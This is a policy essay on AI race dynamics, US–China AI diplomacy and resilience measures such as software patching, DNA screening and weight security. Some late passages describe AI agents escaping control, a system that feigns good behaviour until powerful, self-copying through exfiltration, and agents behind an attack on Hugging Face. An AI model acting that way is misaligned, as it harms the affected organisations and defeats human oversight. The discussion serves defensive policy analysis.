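In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Both teams would prefer that everyone choose complete safety, because each would still win half the time and its expected value would double from 0.25 to 0.5.

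The result changes when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, capped at 1. The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to five cases.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all |
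|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity between teams never lowers the risk of disaster, and adding teams usually doesn't either. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, if enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

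Surprisingly, the risk in every row is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other conditions.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager) qualifies this result by dropping the assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. Information about rivals can raise or lower the risk, because a team has less reason to cut corners if it learns that it is far ahead or far behind, and more reason if it learns that the race is close. The original model already contains part of this effect. With public information and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 20 percent when the lead is 0.8 and 90 percent when it is 0.1.

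*Racing to Ruin* (2026) drops another assumption, that the race ends when somebody wins. It models firms that keep advancing a technology whose dangers they all share. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't properly observe one another, they enter a war of attrition, in which each continues in the hope that the others will give up first, even though it might stop if it were sure they would too.

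Nobody has measured μ or *e* for a real company or country. The models are therefore useful for working out whether a policy raises or lowers the risk, but their percentages are not predictions.

### The case for keeping a lead

People who want their own country to stay ahead can use the 2013 model to support their position. In the model, when capabilities are public, a bigger lead makes the winner safer. A country that slows down alone gives up that lead, and if its rival carries on, the same technology will come from a team with less reason to be careful.

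Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays predicting superhuman AI within years. He thought a healthy lead would give the United States time to deal with safety problems, while a lead of a month or two would leave it no room to pause. He also thought an authoritarian government with far superior AI would be a catastrophe in itself. In his view, China was more likely to accept an agreement once it had clearly lost the race than while it still hoped to win.

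The Trump administration also argues that staying ahead is a form of defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that dangerous Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best protection was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). President Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

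Chinese officials speak differently in public. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), a report from a Hong Kong broadcaster, describes a dinner in New York at which China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for the two countries to make cooperation the main theme of their relationship and manage their differences carefully. An American sceptic might answer that China is still trying to catch up, and in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China remains close enough to believe it can. A Chinese sceptic could point out that Washington asks for cooperation on safety while restricting the chips China needs, which might look like an attempt to preserve the American lead. Distrust of the other side gives both sceptics the same reason not to slow down first.

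The case for keeping a lead also depends on the leader using the extra time for safety. A government that gains a year and spends it building a more powerful system is no safer. In the model, the lead is measured against the second-ranked team, whichever country that team is in, so an American company that is years ahead of China still has little time if another American company is weeks behind. A national lead therefore improves safety only if something makes the country's own companies slow down together when necessary. An ordinary commercial race would not do that, though the government takeover Aschenbrenner expects might.

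The case for slowing down holds only if the rival is willing to slow down too, each side can check that the other has done so, and the danger is large compared with how much it matters who wins.

An invented example shows how much that last comparison matters. If the leading country presses ahead, it is certain to win, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If it slows alone, the rival wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If both slow, the chance of disaster falls to 10 percent, and each is equally likely to win. The leader values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

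| Value the leader puts on a rival's success | Press ahead | Slow alone | Both slow | Chance that the rival follows needed to justify slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.855 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.675 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 | Slowing is never justified |

Two officials can therefore agree about the danger and about what the rival will do, yet still recommend opposite policies. The estimates of danger also matter. If pressing ahead carried only a 10 percent risk, slowing would gain nothing in any of the three rows.

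### Six measures in four worlds

The table below rates six measures from the point of view of a country that is currently ahead. A close rival could take the lead within months, and a distant one would need years. Safety is easy if ordinary engineering is enough, and hard if current methods stop working as AI becomes more capable.

| Measure | Close rival, easy safety | Close rival, hard safety | Distant rival, easy safety | Distant rival, hard safety |
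|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down alone | Harmful | Harmful unless the rival follows | Slightly harmful | Helpful |
| Export controls | Helpful for security | Could go either way | Slightly harmful | Helpful if the leader uses the time |
| Rhetoric about winning | Could go either way | Harmful | Little effect | Harmful |
| Crisis channels | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Verification tools | Slightly helpful | Very helpful | Little effect | Helpful |
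| Shared safety research | Little effect | Helpful if it makes precautions cheaper | Little effect | Helpful |

These are judgements, and someone who thinks a rival's victory would not be very bad would change several of them. Slowing down unilaterally and export controls can each be harmful or helpful, depending on the scenario.

### Slowing down alone

A country far ahead of its rival can slow down without much risk of losing its lead. If making AI safe is hard, the delay may prevent a disaster, and if it is easy, the country loses some of AI's benefits for a while. When the rival is close behind, slowing down may let it take the lead. Whether the policy works therefore depends on how far behind the rival is, which a government may not know, and on how the rival will react.

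Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tried to avoid this bet in the best-known call to slow down in 2026, his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. That was the easy proposal to adopt alone, because evaluators barely slow a company down, whereas a company that slows down without its competitors falls behind.

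Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and cited Meta's decision to delay a model on its own. But a company gives up much less by delaying one model when it finds a problem than by staying behind a competitor for a year, so Meta's delay is little evidence of whether companies would do the latter.

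In late September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the November summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed any "globalist regulation" or other measure that would control or stifle the technology. But he also said that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". His position seems to rule out a slowdown but not every safety rule the two countries might share.

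### Export controls

Export controls are meant to lengthen a country's lead by denying its rival the best chips. In the public-information version of the 2013 model, the winner's safety level equals the lead divided by enmity, so controls reduce safety if they raise enmity proportionally more than they lengthen the lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4. If controls raise the lead to 0.3, safety falls to 0.3 if enmity rises to 1, but improves to 0.5 if enmity rises only to 0.6.

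Being behind may make a rival less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found this effect among its participants. Their behaviour is a poor guide to how governments would act, but the result is consistent with the version of the model in which each team knows only its own capability and weaker teams take more risks. Controls that leave a rival slightly behind might lead it to cut corners to catch up, though if they leave it far behind, its recklessness may not matter much.

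On 16 November the US government tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

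Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, because they are trying to build their own supply. He thinks they are probably many years behind. If he is right, controls are still delaying China. But orders would also be low if restrictions were pushing China towards self-sufficiency, the danger Ord raised about controls on a long timeline.

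Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect. This is some evidence against the claim that controls make all cooperation impossible. It doesn't show that a more demanding agreement would survive the controls, since neither leader had to give up much in Shenzhen.

Trump has also suggested that the United States could sell China its more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A government could offer such sales in exchange for verified safety commitments, which would make the controls easier to defend in scenarios where an agreement is possible. Selling the chips simply because they are old would give up that bargaining power.

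### Talking about winning

Leaders talk about winning because it attracts money and political support. Such talk may do more good than harm if AI is easy to make safe and a rival is close. But it is risky when AI is hard to make safe, because it leads the rival to expect no restraint and makes restraint at home look like defeat. In the two-team example with public information, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent.

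It is much less certain whether speeches change enmity. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted the gap between Trump's public rejection of guardrails and the private talks. Chinese officials presumably noticed it too, and may give more weight to export rules than to slogans. Still, politicians can raise the money that the rhetoric attracts by other means, such as asking for a larger cyber defence budget without claiming that the winner takes everything.

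### Crisis channels and the US–China dialogue

A crisis channel lets two governments warn each other about an accident or ask whether an attack was deliberate. It doesn't require either to slow down or to trust the other very much. If an American company's AI agents shut down a Chinese hospital by mistake, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. The channel would be useful whether the agents were ordinary software with a serious fault or something close to transformative AI.

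The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety and held the first round in September. Later that month they announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe almost the same arrangement, although the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

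Much of the practical work remains. According to VOA, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government first needs a system that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one tells the other, and they will probably need technical staff for the job. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should quickly learn of anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

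The United States doesn't yet meet Triolo's first condition, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that meeting it wouldn't be enough. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to find that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials using the channel during those nine days could have falsely denied any involvement while believing they were telling the truth.

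According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said more generally that the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, notes that Washington hasn't explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Xi and Biden made a narrower commitment about nuclear weapons in 2024.

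The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither government seems to have published results by early December. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Extending the dialogue this way would be sensible if the discussion covered training and internal testing, where the summer's American incidents occurred.

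McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship can support. If so, the dialogue isn't displacing anything better, which would answer the objection that it gives both governments an excuse to avoid harder measures. The dialogue would become harmful if officials took a working hotline as evidence that they had the technology under control.

### Tools to verify an agreement

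Governments need some way to check that the other side is keeping a promise to limit AI. *Racing to Ruin* shows that firms that would stop if their rivals did may keep going when they can't tell whether their rivals will. In the invented example where the leader values a rival's success at 0.5, it needs to be 84 percent confident that the rival will follow before it will stop. A promise from a distrusted government is unlikely to create that much confidence, but inspections might.

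Some promises are harder to verify than others. Large training runs need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could try to count chips, monitor power use or examine records of computation. They would have trouble finding a small secret project or a better algorithm that reduced the computation needed. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions is even harder to check, because those decisions may depend on software and orders that no army would show its rival. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how it would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding.

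The finding that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can be dangerous poses a problem for verification. An inspection that showed two countries to be nearly level could lead both to cut corners on safety. A good verification tool would confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing what the model could do. Officials may want information about a rival's capabilities for other reasons, however. Former American officials who spoke to Chow for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) said that talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A country that joins talks mainly to learn how far its rival has got may make an agreement harder to reach.

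Developing these tools doesn't commit anyone to using them. If AI turns out to be easy to make safe, a government has wasted a modest research budget. If it turns out to be hard and the rival is close, governments will need the tools to write a credible agreement and will have little time to invent them. Complete plans for a halt or a treaty also depend on these tools.

### Sharing safety research

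Rivals seem to have an obvious reason to share safety research, because an accident could harm both. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, lists four dangers that American and Chinese policymakers increasingly recognise: cyberattacks that escalate, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. The two countries are also starting to agree on testing for these dangers before release. The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the research organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks, while the United States has its voluntary 30-day review. One of Bessent's aims for the November talks was to exchange testing practices.

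The race model gives a reason to be selective, however. In the earlier case of two teams with full enmity and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If research halves how much precautions slow a team down, both teams choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero.

Now suppose the research instead means that a team that takes no precautions causes a disaster 80 percent of the time rather than always. Each team still wants to beat its rival, and cutting corners is less dangerous, so each lowers its safety level from 0.5 to 0.25. The chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to 60 percent (0.8 × 0.75). It falls below 50 percent only once a team that takes no precautions causes a disaster less than half the time.

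Real companies may not respond so sharply, and customers or regulators may punish them for skimping on precautions. But the example suggests that rivals should first share research that makes precautions faster or cheaper, such as a test for a dangerous ability that takes an hour instead of a month. Sharing a detailed method for making more useful models could help a rival catch up, even if the method's inventors think of it as safety research.

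### Robust parts and bets

Crisis channels have the best claim to be robust. They cost little, they don't require either country to give up its lead, and an accidental attack is possible in all four worlds. Verification research is robust in the sense of small regret, because it costs a modest amount in the worlds where nobody needs it. Shared work on cheaper precautions is also robust, provided it doesn't transfer much capability.

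A government that slows down unilaterally is betting that its rival is far behind or will slow down too. One that imposes export controls is betting that the lead will last and that the leader will use the extra time, and this bet gets riskier the more hostility the controls create. A government might reasonably make either bet, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify it. Talk of winning the race is harder to defend, because governments can get its benefits in other ways and it does the most harm when AI is hardest to make safe.

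The robust measures alone won't end a race that is already under way. A hotline can keep an accident from becoming a war, but it doesn't give either country a reason to develop its next model more carefully. When the rival is close and AI is hard to make safe, giving them that reason may require an agreement that each can verify the other is keeping. By early December 2026, the United States and China had not announced one.

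## Do defences against AI-enabled harm work whatever AI becomes?

Governments can't count on rivals agreeing to limits, so they also need to build resilience, which is society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever built the AI that causes it. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can restore them whether a criminal, a foreign army or an escaped AI agent wiped the originals.

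Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue for more of this kind of preparation. They think that controlling which AI systems exist gets harder as more developers learn to build advanced ones, and that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones.

### Why defend instead of restrict?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, argue in detail for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They point out that an AI model often can't detect whether a request is harmful. Someone planning to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then to write a persuasive email. Both requests look like ordinary marketing. A model that refused them would be useless to honest customers, so they would rely mainly on defences where the attack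 arrives, such as email filters, web browsers and staff training.

They oppose nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open models, whose weights anyone can download. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Restrictions would also leave more of the economy relying on a few companies' models. A flaw in one model could then expose all its users, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. And if someone leaked a restricted model, a country that had relied on the restriction would have little other protection.

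Narayanan and Kapoor recommend four kinds of policy instead:

- **Strong institutions:** protecting the parts of society that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- **Capacity to respond:** paying for research on AI risks, hiring experts into government and requiring transparency from developers.
- **Specific defences:** building early warning systems, collecting incident reports and encouraging software makers to use AI for security.
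- **Wide access to AI:** promoting competition and open models, and having several regulators instead of one.

They describe the first three as "no regret" policies that will help whatever AI becomes. They admit that wide access could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but would cautiously pursue it for now and change course if necessary. Changing course would be difficult because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so the case for wide access depends partly on AI remaining a normal technology.

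In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions burden companies that make useful tools instead of the people who misuse them. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials eventually removed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They would still accept some modest measures, such as a voluntary government review before a model's release, because the delay gives defenders time to prepare.

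Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to develop defensive technology first. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months because most buildings filter their air and people carry devices that detect the virus. That equipment would work equally well against a natural disease and one designed with AI. He also thinks easy attacks threaten democracy, since frightened people may accept a protector who then stays in power, so he prefers defences that people can use without a central authority.

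### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks AI may soon help people make biological weapons or attack power grids. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments can't keep these abilities out of reach indefinitely. The first model with a particular ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a similar model may run on a gaming laptop. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

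Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The lag between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open ones roughly indicates the buffer's length. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

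In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It measured their lag by looking for earlier closed models that had done about as well.

| Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 months for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
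| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for open models released from January to September 2025, so the buffer seems to have shrunk. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. But AISI may have slightly overstated it, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

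Results on the simulated attack also show one dangerous ability spreading. The attack has 32 steps, involves about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI dates both models' advances to April 2026. In July, CAISI (2026), the US testing centre under its previous name, worked with AISI to test a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, which completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its developer, Moonshot, has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

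So the buffer for completing this attack at all lasted only a few months, but Kimi K3 remains less reliable than the best closed models. The two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

Establishing a real defence takes much longer than a few months. In October 2023, President Biden ordered new rules to make sellers of synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. Officials published the rules in April 2024 and set them to take effect for federally funded research in April 2025, 18 months after Biden's order. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace them.

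A government can gain time by starting before the dangerous ability exists. Toner recommends better forecasting for this reason, along with modest delays to open releases. If a defence takes 18 months to build and open models trail the leading ones by four, officials have to start 14 months before any model has the ability. This requires a lot of confidence in a forecast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which makes them about eight times as long after 14 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded this trend.

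### Four defences in four futures

The table rates four defences. The ratings are judgements, and they assume that a government puts each defence in place before it is needed.

| Defence | AI advances slowly | AI advances quickly and criminals use it | AI systems escape control | AI adds little danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching critical software | Helpful | Very helpful if installation keeps up | Some help | Helpful against ordinary hackers |
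| Screening DNA orders | Helpful | Very helpful | Some help | Helpful against existing biological risks |
| Protecting model weights | Slightly helpful | Helpful, but perhaps only for months | Helpful before an escape | Protects trade secrets |
| Preparing for job losses | Helpful | Helpful, though retraining may fail | Little help | Helpful in a recession |

### Patching critical software

AI can help defenders find flaws in software before attackers do. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzers, tools that feed a program unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers have for years outperformed people at finding flaws. Anyone could download them, but they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems.

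Finding a software flaw doesn't protect a hospital until someone installs the patch. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry worm spread through computers without it, including many in British hospitals. A four-month buffer would have been long enough to install the patch, but those hospitals hadn't installed it in the two months they already had.

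A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was. The joint test of Kimi K3 measured how well models could turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control with an average of 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did so with none. If open models catch up, organisations will have much less time to install a patch before criminals exploit the flaw it fixes.

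Public money should therefore go to installing patches as well as finding flaws. Large technology companies can do this themselves, but schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies often lack the staff. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend using AI to test these organisations' defences and paying outside experts who report flaws.

### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

A laboratory can order DNA by sending a company the sequence it wants. The company can compare the sequence with a list of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. These checks work whether the customer learned about the pathogen from a textbook, a chatbot or a colleague.

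Safeguards on open models are weak. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, and that people who run an open model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. But even with a model's advice, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and screening makes the materials harder to get.

AI can also help an attacker get past the screening. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise the DNA that encodes them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. If each check were independent, someone who ordered 23 versions would have an even chance of getting at least one past the software. But the software would probably flag several of the others,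 so the defence is much stronger if sellers investigate flagged customers and warn one another.

The larger weakness is incomplete coverage, because one seller that doesn't screen can supply a customer whom every other seller has refused. The American rules relied on federal research funding, so they didn't cover buyers spending private money. A law requiring all sellers to screen would close that gap within one country, but foreign sellers would remain a problem.

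### Protecting model weights from theft

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets its abilities immediately and can remove its safeguards. Defenders then lose the adaptation buffer against the thief and anyone else who gets a copy. Weight security is a form of nonproliferation, but it also helps resilience by giving other defences time to work.

One protection against the theft of a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave a developer's network. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send them out in 37 minutes. With a limit of 100 megabits per second, the theft would take about two and a half days, which would give security staff more time to notice. Anthropic announced such limits in 2025. They would also slow an AI system that tried to copy itself elsewhere, but they wouldn't stop an employee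 from leaving with a hard drive.

Securing AI models against theft keeps any given ability out of the wrong hands only until open models catch up, which currently takes months. Security matters more in a race between countries, because a rival that could steal every new model would always keep up with the leader. If AI stops improving and open models catch up completely, stealing a model will bring little benefit.

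### Preparing for job losses

Unemployment insurance can limit the harm to workers replaced by AI, though it can't prevent their replacement. This protection may not be needed soon. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite US unemployment below 5 percent and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. Jobs also consist of many tasks. A truck driver inspects the vehicle, secures the load and handles paperwork, so software that can drive on a motorway doesn't replace the whole job.

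The argument for preparing now is that benefit systems are slow to change. When the pandemic closed businesses in 2020, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, largely because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate the extra payment as a share of each person's former wages. Many people received more than they had earned in their jobs. Better systems would let a government target help in any recession, whether or not AI causes it.

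Sarma and colleagues propose that observed job losses trigger the spending. If AI eliminated a tenth of the 2 million jobs in one occupation, unemployment in a labour force of 170 million would rise by only about 0.12 percentage points, even if nobody found new work. A trigger based on national unemployment would miss this, so officials would need figures for each occupation.

Retraining is a riskier investment because someone has to predict which jobs will remain. If AI soon does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, there may be little to retrain for, and insurance designed to support people between jobs won't be enough either.

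### When attacks outpace defences

Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition. They think AI could give attackers an advantage for a while, as the early internet did when teenagers could bring down major websites. Toner is more pessimistic and doesn't think society's chances are good if several new dangers arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. The time society has to adapt could also disappear if someone found a technique that suddenly made existing open models much better at hacking.

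An attacker whose model succeeds at the simulated network attack once in ten attempts has about a 90 percent chance of at least one success in 22 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Attempts are getting cheaper. AISI estimates that a full run cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

But the simulated network had no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, the first few failed attempts might alert the security team. So the result is more worrying for a small clinic with no security staff than for a bank.

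Buterin considers short timelines the best objection to his view. If superintelligent AI is about five years away, there may not be time to build air filters and secure software everywhere. He first proposes legal liability in response, including for people whose equipment an AI system takes over. This would give hospitals and laboratories a reason to improve their security, though it could bankrupt a hospital that was a victim.

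If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need new permission every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, and the permission would cover every chip or none. He thinks that having this power without using it would do developers little harm, and that the extra time gained by using it could be extremely valuable.

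His proposal would give society time to build defences, but it goes well beyond resilience. Because the permission is all or nothing, a pause would switch off much of the AI that hospitals and power companies use to protect themselves. The special chips would have to replace existing ones first, so a government facing dangerous AI within two years might not be able to impose a pause this way.

### When nobody is in control

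Narayanan and Kapoor think defences against human attackers will also protect people from AI systems that act against human intentions. A well-defended power grid is harder for both people and software to break into. They also expect companies to give AI important work only after it has performed well at less important tasks. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them instead, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

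The paperclip example doesn't cover a system that pretends to behave well until it has enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem and note that advances in AI also make deception easier to detect. They are right only if detection improves at least as fast as deception, and nobody can guarantee that it will.

Many existing defences also rely on attackers having human limits. A criminal gang has few skilled members, and they may fear prison. An AI system could use hundreds of agents at once, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter it. DNA screening would still make it harder for an escaped system to obtain dangerous DNA, unless the system could persuade or pay someone with access to a laboratory.

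The defensive AI could itself escape control. For example, an agent that patches a hospital's computers needs permission to change their software. Security engineers would normally give it only the access its task requires, which limits but can't eliminate the damage it could do.

Toner doesn't extend her argument to loss of control. She notes that people have long experience with criminals using new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves. Resilience could contain a system of roughly human ability and give people time to shut it down. There is much less reason to rely on resilience against a system far more capable than people.

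### If the threat never comes

"No regret" is too strong a term for most of these policies, because the money could have paid for something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government spends $1 billion on hospital computer security. If AI adds no danger, the improvements prevent $300 million of damage from ordinary hackers, so the government is $700 million worse off. If AI makes attacks much more common, the improvements prevent $2 billion of damage. The programme is then worthwhile only if the chance of AI making attacks much more common is above about 41 percent.

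If the improvements prevented $1 billion of ordinary damage, the programme would pay for itself even without any AI threat. A government that does not want to depend on a forecast should therefore start with defences it should already have built. Narayanan and Kapoor note a long-standing argument that governments spend far too little on protection against dangers such as pandemics. If that is right, there should be plenty of such defences to build.

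Governments have neglected these defences anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect this is because resilience requires many institutions to work together, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. A restriction also puts most of the burden on those companies, whereas resilience requires legislators to find the money and thousands of hospitals, laboratories and local agencies to spend it well.

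## When should detailed rules be written?

Many of the policies considered so far need legislation at some point. A law that makes companies screen DNA orders has to define which sequences are dangerous, and a law on incident reporting has to specify which incidents count and how many hours a company has to report them. A detailed rule settles questions that a slogan such as "test models before release" leaves open, so it can be wrong in more ways, and people disagree about whether to write one before anybody knows what advanced AI will be like.

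### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, wrote in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that a government can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but doesn't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harmful effects are obvious, change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that governments know so little at first because many effects appear only once people use a technology on a large scale and build their social and economic lives around it.

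Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could have influenced the car's design fairly easily, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Today the pollution is well known, but cars are difficult to change because so many other things depend on them.

Collingridge advised making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. He also advised developing several technologies at once, to avoid relying on any single one. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, think researchers cite the dilemma more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

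Croy objects that making a decision easy to correct costs money, and that someone who can't foresee the mistakes can't tell how much to spend. For example, an official in 1908 who had no idea that cars would pollute the air couldn't have budgeted for pollution monitors. Following Collingridge's advice therefore requires some ability to foresee mistakes, which Croy thinks people usually have.

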